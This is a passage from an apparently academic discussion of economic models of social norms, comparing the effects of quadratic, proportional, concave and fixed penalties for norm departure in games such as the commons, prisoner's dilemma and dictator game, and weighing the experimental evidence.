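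A fixed norm can match the average amount people take, but not how that amount changes with what they expect others to take. In the payoffs that Velez and colleagues used, the cross-effect is −2.75 and the own curvature is 5.5. With a norm of 1 unit, a β of about 8.7 and the average expectation of 15.4, the best response is 4.6. These numbers imply a slope of about −0.19, so people should take 0.19 units less for every extra unit they expect the others to take. Velez and colleagues estimated that people took 0.10 to 0.12 units *more*, and the slope was positive in all three regions. No choice of m or β in the fixed-norm formula can produce a positive slope.

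Their preferred explanation is a quadratic penalty for departing from the average of the others. With k as the weight on it, the slope in a group of n becomes

(−2.75 + k/(n − 1)) / (5.5 + k)

The weight is still in the denominator, but it is now also in the numerator because others' behaviour changes the norm. In groups of five, the slope becomes positive when k exceeds 11.

The positive slope has other possible explanations. The researchers did not pay people for accurate predictions, and someone who has decided to take a lot may find it comfortable to say that everyone else will too. The groups also stayed together for all ten rounds, so some people, even selfish ones, may have matched the others' restraint to keep it going. Still, a fixed norm on its own looks like a poor description of these players, because something would have to reverse the clearly negative slope it predicts in three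 quite different regions.

Penalties on unequal earnings can also change whether best responses slope up or down. İriş and Santos-Pinto (2012), in *Experimental Cournot Oligopoly and Inequity Aversion*, show that inequity-averse firms treat quantities as substitutes when their outputs are far apart and as complements otherwise. Best responses that slope down in one range and up in another are therefore evidence against a fixed norm, even if average behaviour fits that norm perfectly.

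### Do more demanding norms get less compliance?

So far the norm has been whatever is best for the group, but a community could set a less demanding one. In the commons, two users with a β of 3 exceed a norm of 35 by 2.5 units and a norm of 30 by 5, so the stricter norm still lowers actual use from 37.5 to 35. In the joint project, two players with a β of 1 always reach half of the norm. Under the quadratic formula, then, a more demanding norm leads to larger breaches in both kinds of game.

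*Contracts and Promises* (Miettinen, 2008) makes the penalty depend on harm, which produces a sharper difference between them. Two players agree on a pair of actions. A player who breaks the agreement while the other keeps it suffers a penalty that rises with the other's loss. The penalty can represent court-awarded damages or guilt.

In the commons above, suppose the users agree to take m each. Taking slightly more than m gains a user 120 − 3m per unit and costs the other m per unit. At an agreement of 35, the gain is 15 and the harm is 35. At 30, both are 30. As the agreement gets better for the pair, cheating becomes more profitable and does less harm, so guilt gets weaker. A user who gives the other's loss half the weight of their own gain would keep the agreement at 35 and break it at 30. Miettinen proves for substitutes in general that a player who is just willing to keep one agreement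 will break every more efficient one.

In the joint project, doing slightly less than an agreed m raises a player's own payoff by m per unit and lowers the partner's by 3m. The gain and the loss grow in proportion, so a player who gives the partner's loss a weight of one third or more keeps every agreement, including the best one at 6. Miettinen's theorem for complements applies only if the complementarity is strong enough that the harm from cheating doesn't shrink as both players' agreed actions rise. In that case, a player who would break one agreement but keep a more efficient one would also keep the most efficient agreement.

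Unlike the quadratic penalty, this one has a sharp corner at the agreement, so people can comply exactly, and it disappears when the other side cheats. In the commons, a norm-follower with a quadratic penalty and a β of 3 still holds back when the other user is selfish, taking 33.3 while the selfish user takes 43.3. Someone with Miettinen's kind of guilt feels none toward a selfish user, so both go back to taking 40. Which penalty is more realistic probably depends on whether people see the norm as a duty or as one side of a bargain.

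Some experimental evidence supports the difference between substitutes and complements. Miettinen cites work by Suetens in which players could communicate before choosing. Cooperation stayed above the selfish equilibrium even after 30 rounds with complements, but decayed with substitutes, as it usually does when people cannot talk. The result fits Miettinen's theorems but does not show that harm-based guilt is the cause, since complements would also amplify the effect of a few people who keep their word for any other reason.

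### The same norm under different contracts

Employers can use pay to change whether one worker's effort helps or harms another. In *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in Firms*, Huck, Kübler and Weibull (2010) study a firm whose output is the sum of its workers' efforts. They assume the norm is the effort that is best for the workers as a group. That effort depends on how the firm pays them, so a norm defined this way can raise output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

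We can see this in the quadratic formula by taking four workers for whom effort x costs x²/2 and comparing a β of 0 with a β of 1.

| How the firm pays | Selfish effort | Norm | Effort at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times the team's average effort | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 times own effort | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Salary plus 8 times (own effort − average) | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Under team pay, each worker receives only a quarter of what their effort adds to the wage bill, and the norm leads them to work harder. Under individual piece rates, nobody's effort affects anyone else's pay, so a selfish worker already makes the effort the norm requires. Under relative pay, each worker's effort lowers the others' pay, so the workers would be best off if nobody made an effort, and a norm of looking after each other halves the firm's output.

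In all three rows the workers' efforts are independent in the sense used above, since no one's marginal pay depends on what the others do. Huck and colleagues link the efforts through the norm. In their main application, workers feel the norm more strongly when their colleagues live up to it, so the weight depends on others' behaviour, which can lead to several equilibria. *Optimal Contracting with Endogenous Social Norms* (2008) instead links the efforts by defining the norm as the average action of a worker's peers.

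When the weight depends on what others do, a higher bonus can also reduce effort. If the firm raises team pay and effort stays the same, everyone is further below the level that would be best for the group. Workers then have less reason to feel bound by a norm that their colleagues are ignoring. With a fixed β, a higher bonus cannot reduce effort. In the table's first row, effort is always five eighths of the bonus rate, so it rises with the bonus.

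Huck and colleagues cite as evidence a field experiment by Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, who studied fruit pickers under relative pay and piece rates. The pickers worked much less hard under relative pay when they could see each other's effort. Lower effort under relative pay is weak evidence by itself, because the effort of selfish workers in the table also drops from 8 to 6. The effect of visibility is stronger evidence, because selfish workers who face no consequences from their colleagues would have no reason to care who is watching. But it also suggests that the pickers were responding at least partly to pressure from the people next to them, not only to an internalised duty.

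## Can the weight change which equilibria exist?

At the lake and in the joint project, a heavier weight on the norm moved the equilibrium gradually. In other games, a small change in the weight can remove an equilibrium or add one. A simple example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. A selfish player defects whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium between selfish players, although both would earn more if both cooperated.

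Now suppose that the norm is to cooperate and that defecting carries a penalty c. A player's utility becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 − c | 1 − c |

A player facing a cooperator gains 2 in material payoff by defecting, so they cooperate only if c is above 2. Against a defector, they gain only 1 by defecting, so they cooperate whenever c is above 1.

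If c is below 1, defecting is still the dominant strategy, and the penalty lowers the players' utility without changing what they do. Between 1 and 2, each player prefers the opposite of what the other does, so there are two equilibria in which one cooperates and the other defects, and a third in which each cooperates with probability c − 1. Above 2, cooperating dominates, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. McCannon (2018), in *Social norms and cooperation*, finds a similar progression in a model where utility can depend on beliefs. As the preference for complying gets stronger, players first cooperate with some probability and then with certainty.

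In the middle range, people oddly cooperate with defectors and cheat cooperators, because defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector in this game. Suppose instead that a lone defector earned 4 and mutual defectors earned 2 each. Defecting would then gain 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, and with c between 1 and 2 each player would want to do the same as the other. The fixed penalty cannot change which of these two patterns a game has, because it lowers the utility from defecting by the same amount whether the other player cooperates or defects. For the same reason, a fixed norm could not change the sign of the best-response slope.

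### From β to c

In the quadratic formula, c is the penalty for defecting minus the penalty for cooperating. Suppose cooperating means 10 units of effort, defecting means none, and the norm is 10. Then c = (β/2)(0 − 10)² = 50β, so c reaches the thresholds of 1 and 2 at β = 0.02 and β = 0.04.

The thresholds depend heavily on the size of the departure. If defecting meant 5 units of effort and the material payoffs stayed the same, c would be only 12.5β and both thresholds would be four times as high. A less demanding norm also weakens the penalty. With a norm of 8, someone who makes no effort is 8 units away from it and someone who makes 10 units is 2 away, so c = (β/2)(64 − 4) = 30β and the thresholds rise to about 0.033 and 0.067.

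### Feeling bound only towards cooperators

Suppose the penalty applies only when the other player cooperates, like the guilt in Miettinen's model, so the bottom right entry in the table goes back to 1. A player facing a cooperator still cooperates if c is above 2. But a player facing a defector earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever c is. Mutual defection is therefore always an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is also one when c is above 2.

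A heavier weight reduces the trust that cooperation requires. If a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) − cp. Cooperating is better if p is above 1/(c − 1), which is one half when c is 3, a quarter when c is 5 and a tenth when c is 11. A player with a large c will therefore cooperate even if the other will probably defect, but not if the other is certain to defect.

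People may fall somewhere between the two kinds of penalty. *The Power of Conventions* (Li, 2005) gives players two motives, a discomfort at breaking a convention and a dislike of conforming more than the other player does, and multiplies both by a weight θ. In one example, a lone defector earns 8, mutual cooperation pays 6, mutual defection pays 5 and a lone cooperator earns 4. If breaking the convention costs θ and conforming alone costs 4θ, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once θ reaches 2, but mutual defection is an equilibrium at every θ. If breaking it costs 2θ and conforming alone costs θ, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium once θ is above 1. So a high θ rules out mutual defection only if people dislike breaking the convention enough relative to how much they dislike conforming alone.

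A heavier weight can also add a bad equilibrium. Li changes the payoff from mutual defection to −5, which turns the example into a game of chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for selfish players. Suppose the costs are again θ for breaking the convention and 4θ for conforming alone. If both players have a θ between 2 and 3, each cooperates whatever the other does. If both have a θ above 3, mutual defection becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation, because each player would rather join the other in defecting than be the only one to cooperate.

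### López-Pérez's model

López-Pérez (2008), in *Aversion to norm-breaking*, builds a general model on a conditional penalty. Some players are selfish. The others, whom he calls principled, have the utility

U = π, for a player who has complied with the norm

U = π − g·r, for a player who has broken it

where π is again the material payoff, r is the number of players who have complied, and g, which is greater than zero, measures how strongly the player has internalised the norm. Anyone who has had no choice to make counts as having complied. The penalty doesn't depend on how large the breach was or how much harm it did. López-Pérez interprets it as shame, which he takes to be worse for someone who compares badly with others and to vanish when everybody has misbehaved.

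He also derives the norm from the game. He scores each possible outcome as the players' total payoff minus δ times the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, where δ lies between 0 and 1. The fair outcome is the one with the highest score, and the norm is for everyone to act in the way that leads to it. Once a player knows that somebody has deviated, the norm allows any action.

In the dictator game, the fair outcome is an equal split. A principled dictator with a sum M can keep M/2 without shame, or keep everything and lose g to shame, for a utility of M − g, because the recipient counts as a complier. The dictator gives half if g is above M/2 and nothing if it is below. Any other gift would cost money and bring the same shame. The quadratic formula, by contrast, allows every gift below half but never half itself. López-Pérez acknowledges that real gifts are scattered between zero and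 half, and he suggests letting the penalty grow with the size of the breach.

López-Pérez's second game is a market with two firms. With the lake's payoffs, the norm is again 30 each and the selfish equilibrium 40 each. He proves that 40 each is an equilibrium whatever the share of principled players, even if all of them are. If one user breaks the norm by taking 40, the other feels no shame about breaking it and takes 40 too.

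There may also be an equilibrium in which principled users take exactly 30. If both users know that the other is principled, a user who expects the other to take 30 could earn 2,025 by taking 45, compared with 1,800 for complying, so both comply if g is at least 225. If only half of all users are principled, g must be at least 288, and if only a tenth are, it must be at least 1,070. The threshold rises because shame depends on the other user having complied, which is less likely when fewer users are principled. By contrast, with the quadratic penalty and a fixed norm, two users whose β was 3 always settled at 35.

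Experiments on such markets give the model some support. López-Pérez cites a survey reporting that many participants in one-shot games tried to restrain output, while the rest chose amounts near the selfish equilibrium. When people played repeatedly with changing partners, restraint tended to fade. A model with both equilibria is compatible with this, but explaining why groups usually move from restraint to selfishness also requires an account of how people's beliefs change.

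His analysis of the centipede game shows that selfish players can change their behaviour as well. Two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking the larger part of a growing pot. The norm is to pass every time, because the pot is largest at the end. If everyone were known to be selfish, the first player would take immediately, since each player would expect the other to take at the next opportunity.

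In the four-move version that López-Pérez analyses, the second player can take 3.20 dollars at the last move or pass and receive 1.60. Principled players therefore pass at the last move only if g is above 1.60, but they still pass at the first three moves if g is between 0.80 and 1.60. A selfish second player gets 0.80 by taking at the second move. Passing eventually yields 3.20 if the first player is principled and 0.40 if the first player is selfish, so passing is better if the chance of a principled opponent is above one in seven. If more than a seventh of all players are principled, everybody passes at the first two moves, and the selfish players do so purely for the money. In the experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey that López-Pérez set out to explain, most people passed at first, and more of them took as the end approached.

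### A smooth penalty that makes behaviour jump

López-Pérez's penalty is all or nothing, and the prisoner's dilemma offers only two actions, so it isn't surprising that they have thresholds. But behaviour can also jump when players choose from a continuous range and the penalty is quadratic. Suppose two players each choose an action from 0 to 10, and player 1's material payoff is

1.5(x₁ − 5)(x₂ − 5) − ½(x₁ − 5)²

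Player 2's payoff is the same with the subscripts swapped. Each player gains by being on the same side of 5 as the other. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x₁ − 5 = 1.5(x₂ − 5)

so a selfish player wants to be one and a half times as far from 5 as the other, within the allowed range. If player 2 chooses 6, player 1 chooses 6.5, player 2 then prefers 7.25, and the two push each other up to 10. If they start below 5, they push each other down to 0. The equilibria are 0, 5 and 10, but the one at 5 survives only if neither player ever strays from it. At 0 and at 10 each player earns 25, and at 5 they earn nothing.

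The norm is now 10, with the usual penalty (β/2)(x₁ − 10)², and both players are at 0. If player 1 raises x₁ slightly, their material payoff falls at a rate of 2.5 per unit and the penalty falls at a rate of 10β per unit. The increase is worthwhile only if β is above 0.25.

| β | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 5 and 10 |
| 0.1 | 0, 3.75 and 10 |
| 0.2 | 0, 1.67 and 10 |
| 0.25 | 0 and 10 |
| Above 0.25 | 10 |

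Two players who start at 0 stay there when β is 0.24 but end up at 10 when it is 0.26, even though neither player's utility changes abruptly at 0.25. If β is 0.3 and the partner stays at 0, a player moves only to about 0.4. The partner's best response to 0.4 is about 0.8, the first player's best response to that is about 1.3, and the twelfth response reaches 10. The slope of the best response is 1.5/(1 + β), which is above one when β is below 0.5, so each reaction is larger than the one that prompted it until the players reach the edge of the range. In the joint project the slope was below one, so the reactions shrank towards zero and effort rose smoothly.

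The middle equilibrium is a tipping point. As β rises, it falls from 5 towards 0, so a smaller initial increase is enough to move the players to 10. When β reaches 0.25, the middle equilibrium meets the one at 0 and both disappear.

If a campaign temporarily raises β from 0.2 to 0.3, the players stay at 10 after β falls back to 0.2, because 10 is an equilibrium at every weight, including zero. Their behaviour then differs from before the campaign, even though the weight is the same.

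The process is harder to start when only one player cares about the norm. If that is player 1, and player 2 is selfish, player 2 stays at 0 until player 1 goes above 1.67, which requires a β above 0.5. Above that β, player 2 also ends up at 10.

### What the weight leaves to expectations

When β is 0.1, players with the same utility functions can end up at 0 or at 10, depending on what each expects the other to choose. If each expects 4, they move up towards 10, and if each expects 3.5, they move down towards 0. Expectations also matter in the prisoner's dilemma with a conditional penalty, where a large c makes mutual cooperation possible but each player must still expect the other to cooperate.

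In *A taste for fairness*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2005) makes such expectations part of the definition of a social norm. In her account, a person who knows that a rule applies prefers to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it in such situations (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Those others may also be ready to punish them if they don't. A norm exists if enough people have this conditional preference, but they follow it only if they also have the expectations. On this view, a community can have a norm of honesty even if nobody in it is currently honest.

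Her utility function subtracts k times the largest loss that any breach of the norm inflicts on another player, where k is the person's sensitivity to the norm. In the original prisoner's dilemma, suppose the norm is to cooperate if the other player does. A cooperator loses 3 when the other player defects, so c is 3k and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when k is above two thirds. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any k, because defecting against a defector doesn't breach the norm.

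The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out Bicchieri's argument that a norm turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Players in the new game rank mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting on a cooperator, and finally cooperating with a defector. The conditional penalty produces this ranking when c is between 4 and 5. The entry also notes that Bicchieri's account does not explain how people arrive at self-confirming expectations.

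People can also differ in how many others they think must comply. In larger groups, this lets a few people set off a large change. Suppose that joining a strike costs each of 100 workers 30 dollars, and that a worker who stays at work feels a loss of g dollars for every colleague on strike, as in López-Pérez's model. A worker joins once more than 30 colleagues have joined if g is 1, and once more than 10 have joined if g is 3. Both a full strike and no strike are equilibria at either weight. But if 11 organisers strike whatever happens, everyone else joins if g is 3 and nobody else does if g is 1. López-Pérez (2009), in *Followers and leaders*, suggests that this kind of reciprocal compliance may explain why successful strikes and revolutions snowball and why leaders can persuade others to join.

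#### Do people's norms depend on what others do?

In dictator games, people often expect dictators to act less fairly than they think dictators should. In a survey of 126 people that Bicchieri reports, 68 percent said a dictator with 10 dollars ought to split it equally, but almost 56 percent expected keeping everything to be the most common choice. If people need both expectations to follow a norm, many dictators who think sharing is right will feel free not to share.

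Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, tested this by telling some dictators what earlier participants had done and others what earlier participants thought one should do. Each kind of information affected gifts, but when dictators received both and the two conflicted, only the information about behaviour did. The dictators were not simply protecting themselves from exploitation, since other dictators' choices had no effect on anyone's payoff in this game. The result fits Bicchieri's view that people need the empirical expectation, but it does not show that they also need the normative one.

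In *The influence of empirical and normative expectations on cooperation*, Kölle and Quercia (2021) looked for conditional norms in a public goods game. Participants played in groups of four with 20 tokens each, and the experimenters doubled the common pot. A separate set of participants rated how appropriate each contribution was and earned money if their rating matched the most common one. When the others' contributions were known, the raters considered it most appropriate to match them, even if the others had contributed nothing. They even rated contributing at least five tokens more than the others as somewhat inappropriate. This is good evidence for a conditional penalty, at least when people know what the others contributed.

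When the others' contributions were unknown, the raters considered it most appropriate to contribute all 20 tokens, but on average they expected people to contribute 10.3. The 64 people who played the game contributed an average of 9.6. Kölle and Quercia estimated that the weight players gave to these ratings was clearly positive when the others' contributions were known and close to zero when they were not. They conclude that norms lose their influence when people don't expect others to comply.

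However, the estimate near zero is very imprecise. It rests on one choice per person, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2.7 to 2.6. That range just includes the 2.5 estimated for known contributions, so the players may have cared equally about the norm in both situations. The raters recommended 20 tokens but expected 10.3, which is much firmer evidence that people can agree on a norm without expecting each other to follow it.

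## How much depends on the penalty being quadratic?

Nothing in the idea of a fair norm requires a modeller to square the departure from it. López-Pérez's shame, for example, is the same for a small breach as for a large one. The dictator with 100 dollars and a norm of keeping 50 is a simple case for comparing the alternatives. Let d be the number of dollars the dictator keeps beyond 50, and let w be the weight on a penalty that isn't quadratic. The penalty could be

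- quadratic, (β/2)d²
- proportional to the distance, wd
- concave, such as w√d, so that the first dollar costs the most
- a fixed cost w for any breach at all.

The table puts them on one scale by asking how large the penalty would be for keeping all 100 dollars.

| Penalty for keeping everything | Kept, quadratic | Kept, any of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 81.25 | 100 |
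| 60 | 70.83 | 50 |
| 100 | 62.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 56.25 | 50 |

With the proportional penalty, each dollar the dictator takes beyond 50 raises utility by 1 and reduces it by w. The dictator therefore takes all of them if w is below 1 and none if it is above 1. With the concave penalty, each dollar taken adds less to the penalty than the one before, so stopping partway is never best. The dictator takes all 50 extra dollars if they are worth more than the whole penalty, and none if they are worth less. The same is true of a fixed penalty.

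The three dictators behave differently when they can keep less. Suppose the penalty for keeping all 100 dollars is 30, so all three keep everything. If the experimenter caps what a dictator may keep at 60 dollars, the proportional dictator takes the full 60. The concave dictator would incur a penalty of 13.4 for a gain of 10 and so splits equally, as does the fixed-penalty dictator. At a cap of 70, the concave dictator takes all 70 and the fixed-penalty dictator still splits equally. People with a concave or fixed penalty can therefore follow the norm when they could gain little by breaking it, yet take as much as possible when they could gain a lot. With a quadratic penalty, by contrast, nearly everyone departs slightly from the norm and few depart far from it.

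### Flat or kinked at the norm

A dictator with a quadratic penalty never complies exactly, because the penalty's slope is zero at the norm, so taking slightly more than 50 dollars always raises the dictator's utility. The same is true of any penalty with zero slope at the norm, such as the cube of the distance. A proportional penalty has a kink there instead, and its slope is w from the first cent. If w is 2, each extra cent the dictator takes adds a penalty worth two cents, so the dictator keeps exactly 50 dollars.

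The distinction between penalties that allow exact compliance and those that rule it out is less sharp in practice than in theory. A penalty of 2d^1.1 is flat at the norm, so exact compliance is never optimal, but the best choice exceeds 50 dollars by less than a twentieth of a cent, which is too small for any experiment to detect.

A modeller can also add a linear term to the quadratic penalty, which puts a kink at the norm. With the penalty wd + (β/2)d², the dictator keeps 50 + (1 − w)/β, up to the limit of 100, and exactly 50 once w reaches 1. If β is 0.01, everyone with a w of 0.5 or less gives nothing, someone with a w of 0.75 gives 25, and everyone with a w of 1 or more gives half. If w varies across people, gifts would cluster at zero and at half, with some scattered between, which is roughly what happens in dictator games. Andreoni and Bernheim list a "fortuitously kinked" utility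 function among the awkward assumptions a fairness theory needs to explain equal splits. The kink seems less fortuitous if half is the norm and people regard even a small departure from it as a violation. But it doesn't explain why anonymity makes equal splits rarer, unless w falls when nobody is watching.

Partial compliance depends on the curvature of the whole utility function, as Kessler and Leider point out, and the material payoff can supply that curvature. In their public good game, where a selfish player picks 5 and the norm is 10, the cost of contributing rises with the square of the contribution. With a proportional penalty of weight w, the player chooses 5 + w/2, which is 7 when w is 4. Once w reaches 10, the player complies exactly, which never happens with the quadratic penalty. A fixed penalty for any breach still produces either full compliance or none, because moving from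 5 to 10 costs the player 25, and the player does so only if the penalty is larger than that.

### One-sided penalties

Kessler and Leider penalise only actions below the norm. In their experiment this hardly matters, since the norm is the best action for the pair and no one has a material reason to exceed it. It matters more in the orchestra, where some members would exceed the norm if left alone.

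Suppose the norm is again six hours' practice and the orchestra members' private ideals are spread evenly from two hours to ten. Under a two-sided quadratic penalty with a β of 1, practice ranges from four hours to eight and averages six. If the penalty applies only to practising less than the norm, members whose ideals are above six hours practise as much as they privately want, and the average rises to 6.5.

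The shape of the penalty matters here too. With a proportional, two-sided penalty and a w of 2, the two-hour and ten-hour members again practise four and eight hours, but the half of the orchestra whose ideals lie between four and eight hours now practises exactly six. The one-sided version brings only those with ideals between four and six to the norm, and the average is 6.75 hours.

### Liberal and strict societies

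The most thorough study of these shapes is by the economists Michaeli and Spiro, in *Norm Conformity across Societies* (2015). Each person in their model has a private opinion t and publicly states an opinion s, which need not be the same. Stating something other than t causes private discomfort, and departing from the norm brings social pressure. The person picks s to minimise

|s − t|^q + K|s − norm|^p

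where K is the weight on the pressure, q is the curvature of the discomfort and p is the curvature of the pressure. They call a society "liberal" if p is above 1, so that it tolerates small departures and punishes large ones severely, and "strict" if p is below 1, so that it punishes small departures almost as heavily as large ones. The labels are theirs, and the mathematics does not depend on them.

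Their first proposition covers q = 1, where each step away from one's own opinion is equally unpleasant. In a liberal society, people close to the norm say what they think and people further away compromise. In a strict society, people close to the norm conform fully and people further away say what they think.

For example, suppose K is 0.8, the norm is 0, and private opinions are spread evenly from −1 to 1. With p = 2, the marginal pressure at a stated opinion s is 1.6s, and the marginal discomfort of moving towards the norm is 1. These are equal at s = 0.625, so nobody states anything more extreme than that. With p = ½, a compromise is never best. A person with private opinion t either conforms, which brings discomfort of |t|, or speaks freely, which brings pressure of 0.8√|t|. Conforming is better when |t| is below 0.64.

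| Private opinion | Stated opinion, p = 2 | Stated opinion, p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 1 |

The strict society puts more pressure than the liberal one on every opinion between the norm and the extremes, and the same pressure on the extremes themselves. At 0.25, for instance, the pressure is 0.4 in the strict society and 0.05 in the liberal one. Yet the most extreme statements are at 1 in the strict society and at 0.625 in the liberal one. Someone whose opinion is 1 would add 0.375 to their discomfort by stating 0.625 instead. In the liberal society this reduces the pressure by 0.49, which is enough to make them do it. In the strict society it reduces the pressure by only 0.17, so they state their actual opinion.

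Harsher pressure therefore makes the remaining dissent more extreme, but it doesn't increase dissent overall. The average distance between stated opinions and the norm is smaller in the strict society (0.30) than in the liberal one (0.43), because 64 percent of the strict society conforms. The result also requires K to be below 1. At a K of 1.2, everybody in the strict society conforms.

Michaeli and Spiro suggest tax evasion as an application, since q = 1 is plausible for money. Suppose the expected fine follows the same two formulas, with sums in units of $10,000. Under the convex fine, someone who owes $5,000 pays nothing, and someone who owes $20,000 evades $6,250. Under the concave fine, the person who owes $5,000 pays in full, and the person who owes $20,000 pays nothing.

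#### When discomfort is curved too

For other values of q, the result depends on whether p is larger or smaller than q. As the gap between their private opinion and the norm widens, people close a larger share of it if p is above q, and a smaller share if p is below q. In the musician's utility function, p and q both equal 2, and because they are equal, everyone with the same β closed the same fraction of the gap. With a proportional penalty, as in the orchestra above, a member one hour from the norm closes the whole gap, one four hours away closes half of it, and one eight hours away would close a quarter.

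The strangest case arises when a small untruth is very uncomfortable and a larger one is not much worse. Let q be ½, p be 1 and K be 1.25. The discomfort of conforming fully is then √|t| and the penalty for speaking freely is 1.25|t|, so people within 0.64 of the norm say what they think, and those further away, who privately dislike it most, conform fully. Michaeli and Spiro call this an inversion of opinions. They see no theoretical reason to prefer convex to concave discomfort, and cite some experiments that suggest it is concave.

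#### Where the norm can settle

So far the norm has been fixed at 0. Michaeli and Spiro also consider a norm equal to the average stated opinion, with private opinions spread evenly over a range. In a liberal society, this norm must lie at the centre of the range. Nobody conforms fully, so everyone's stated opinion stays on the same side of the norm as their private one. If the norm were off-centre, the opinions stated on the wider side would pull the average away from it.

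A strict society can keep a norm that doesn't represent its members, because the opinions of people who conform fully don't affect the average. With q = 1, this requires everyone to conform. When K = 0.8 and p = ½, the pressure is too weak for that, so only the central norm is possible. When K = 1.2, people within 1.44 of the norm conform, so any norm from −0.44 to 0.44 can sustain itself. Under the inversion of opinions, not everyone has to conform. In the example above, any norm from −0.36 to 0.36 is the average of the people near it, who speak freely, while those further away repeat it.

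Michaeli and Spiro read this as a sign that strictness is a tool for maintaining biased norms. The model shows that strictness makes such norms possible, but not that anyone adopts it for that purpose.

### Is real social pressure convex or concave?

Michaeli and Spiro cite an experiment by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, as evidence that curvature differs between places. In 16 cities, 1,120 students played a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. After seeing the contributions, each player could spend up to ten tokens punishing each of the others, and every token spent took three from the punished player. Michaeli and Spiro describe the punishment as convex in Copenhagen, Bonn and Melbourne and concave in Riyadh and Muscat.

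The published averages are too coarse to establish this, because they group shortfalls into just two ranges, 1 to 10 tokens and 11 to 20. In Boston, people spent an average of 0.96 in the lower range and 2.74 in the upper one, or 2.9 times as much. The midpoints of the ranges are 5.5 and 15.5, a ratio of 2.8, so punishment in Boston looks almost exactly proportional to the shortfall. But if the typical shortfalls were 7 and 14, the same figures would look convex, and if they were 4 and 16, they would look concave. The typical shortfalls could easily differ between cities, since average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Herrmann and colleagues also measured each shortfall from the punisher's own contribution, which need not be what the group considered fair.

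Punishment of people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more clearly differed between the cities, while punishment of those who had contributed less varied only weakly (p = 0.059). Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019), in *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*, sorted the same students into two types. About 65 percent punished only low contributors, and 35 percent punished high contributors as well. The second type made up more than half of the students in Muscat and Riyadh but less than a fifth in Nottingham and Copenhagen. They modelled punishment as changing in a straight line on each side of the punisher's contribution, so their model can't test for curvature.

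These results are better evidence that pressure is one-sided in some places and two-sided in others. But punishing a generous player doesn't always enforce a norm against generosity. Herrmann and colleagues found that people punished generous players more after being punished themselves in the previous round, which looks like revenge.

In *Who Punishes?*, Andrews breaks the same data down by each possible contribution, pooling all 16 cities. Those estimates imply that someone who contributed all 20 tokens spent about 0.5 on punishing a shortfall of 5, 0.9 on a shortfall of 10, 1.6 on 15 and 2.8 on 20. Starting from the same figure at a shortfall of 5, proportional punishment would reach 1.9 at 20 and quadratic punishment would reach 7.6. Pressure in this game therefore seems convex, but much closer to proportional than to quadratic. It is not yet known whether the curvature differs between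 cities, but it could be estimated for each one from Herrmann and colleagues' public data.

Some evidence also supports concave pressure. Michaeli and Spiro note that in Krupka and Weber's ratings of dictator game choices, appropriateness falls fastest close to the equal split. This pattern depends on treating the steps between verbal ratings as equal in size, which is a strong assumption. Michaeli and Spiro's model can be tested without that assumption, because it predicts that raising K increases the number of people who comply exactly only if p is 1 or less. Fewer dictators split equally under greater anonymity, which is consistent with a p of 1 or less, but equally consistent with Andreoni and Bernheim's theory that people want to look fair.

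Michaeli and Spiro's own test uses survey answers about prayer from 16 countries where Islam is the main religion. They treat praying several times a day as the norm and never praying as the largest departure from it, and they measure strictness by how many people agree that the only acceptable religion is their own. If strictness discourages compromise, stricter countries should have a larger combined share of people at these two extremes, and they do. But the whole effect comes from people who pray several times a day, since the share who never pray is unrelated to strictness. The effect could also be explained by devoutness, because people in more devout countries might both pray more and be less tolerant of other religions. The result held after controlling for how many people call themselves religious, but with only 16 countries it is weak evidence, and Michaeli and Spiro urge caution.

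All of this concerns pressure from other people. The penalty from guilt or a sense of duty could have quite a different shape, which we cannot infer from punishment data.

### What the square makes easy, and what it hides

With a quadratic penalty, the marginal penalty rises linearly with the departure from the norm. If the marginal material payoff is also linear, as in the lake and joint-project examples, each player's best response is linear, and a modeller can find an interior equilibrium by solving linear equations. A quadratic penalty also ensures that each player has a single best action whenever the material payoff is linear or concave.

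With a fixed penalty, even two identical people may have to behave differently in equilibrium. Suppose each user of the lake loses 150 for catching more than the norm of 30. If one keeps to 30, the other gains 225 before the penalty by taking 45, and so breaks the norm. The first would then gain only 56 before the penalty by breaking it too, and so complies. In equilibrium one user takes 30 and the other takes 45, and nothing in their preferences determines which is which. They can't both take 40 in equilibrium, because either would then rather comply. With the quadratic penalty and a β of 3, both take 35.

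A fixed norm also made players less responsive to each other because the penalty was squared. A proportional penalty has no curvature, so it leaves the slope of an interior best response unchanged. With this penalty and a w of 15, two users of the lake also take 35 each, but each still adjusts by half a unit for every unit the other changes, as a selfish user does. If one of them becomes selfish, the other drops to exactly 30, compared with 33.3 under the quadratic penalty. Once w is 30 or more, both users keep exactly to the norm.

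The direction of the response, however, does not depend on the shape of the penalty, because other people's actions still affect only the material payoff. The positive slope among the Colombian fishing communities is therefore evidence against any penalty around a fixed norm, not just the quadratic one.

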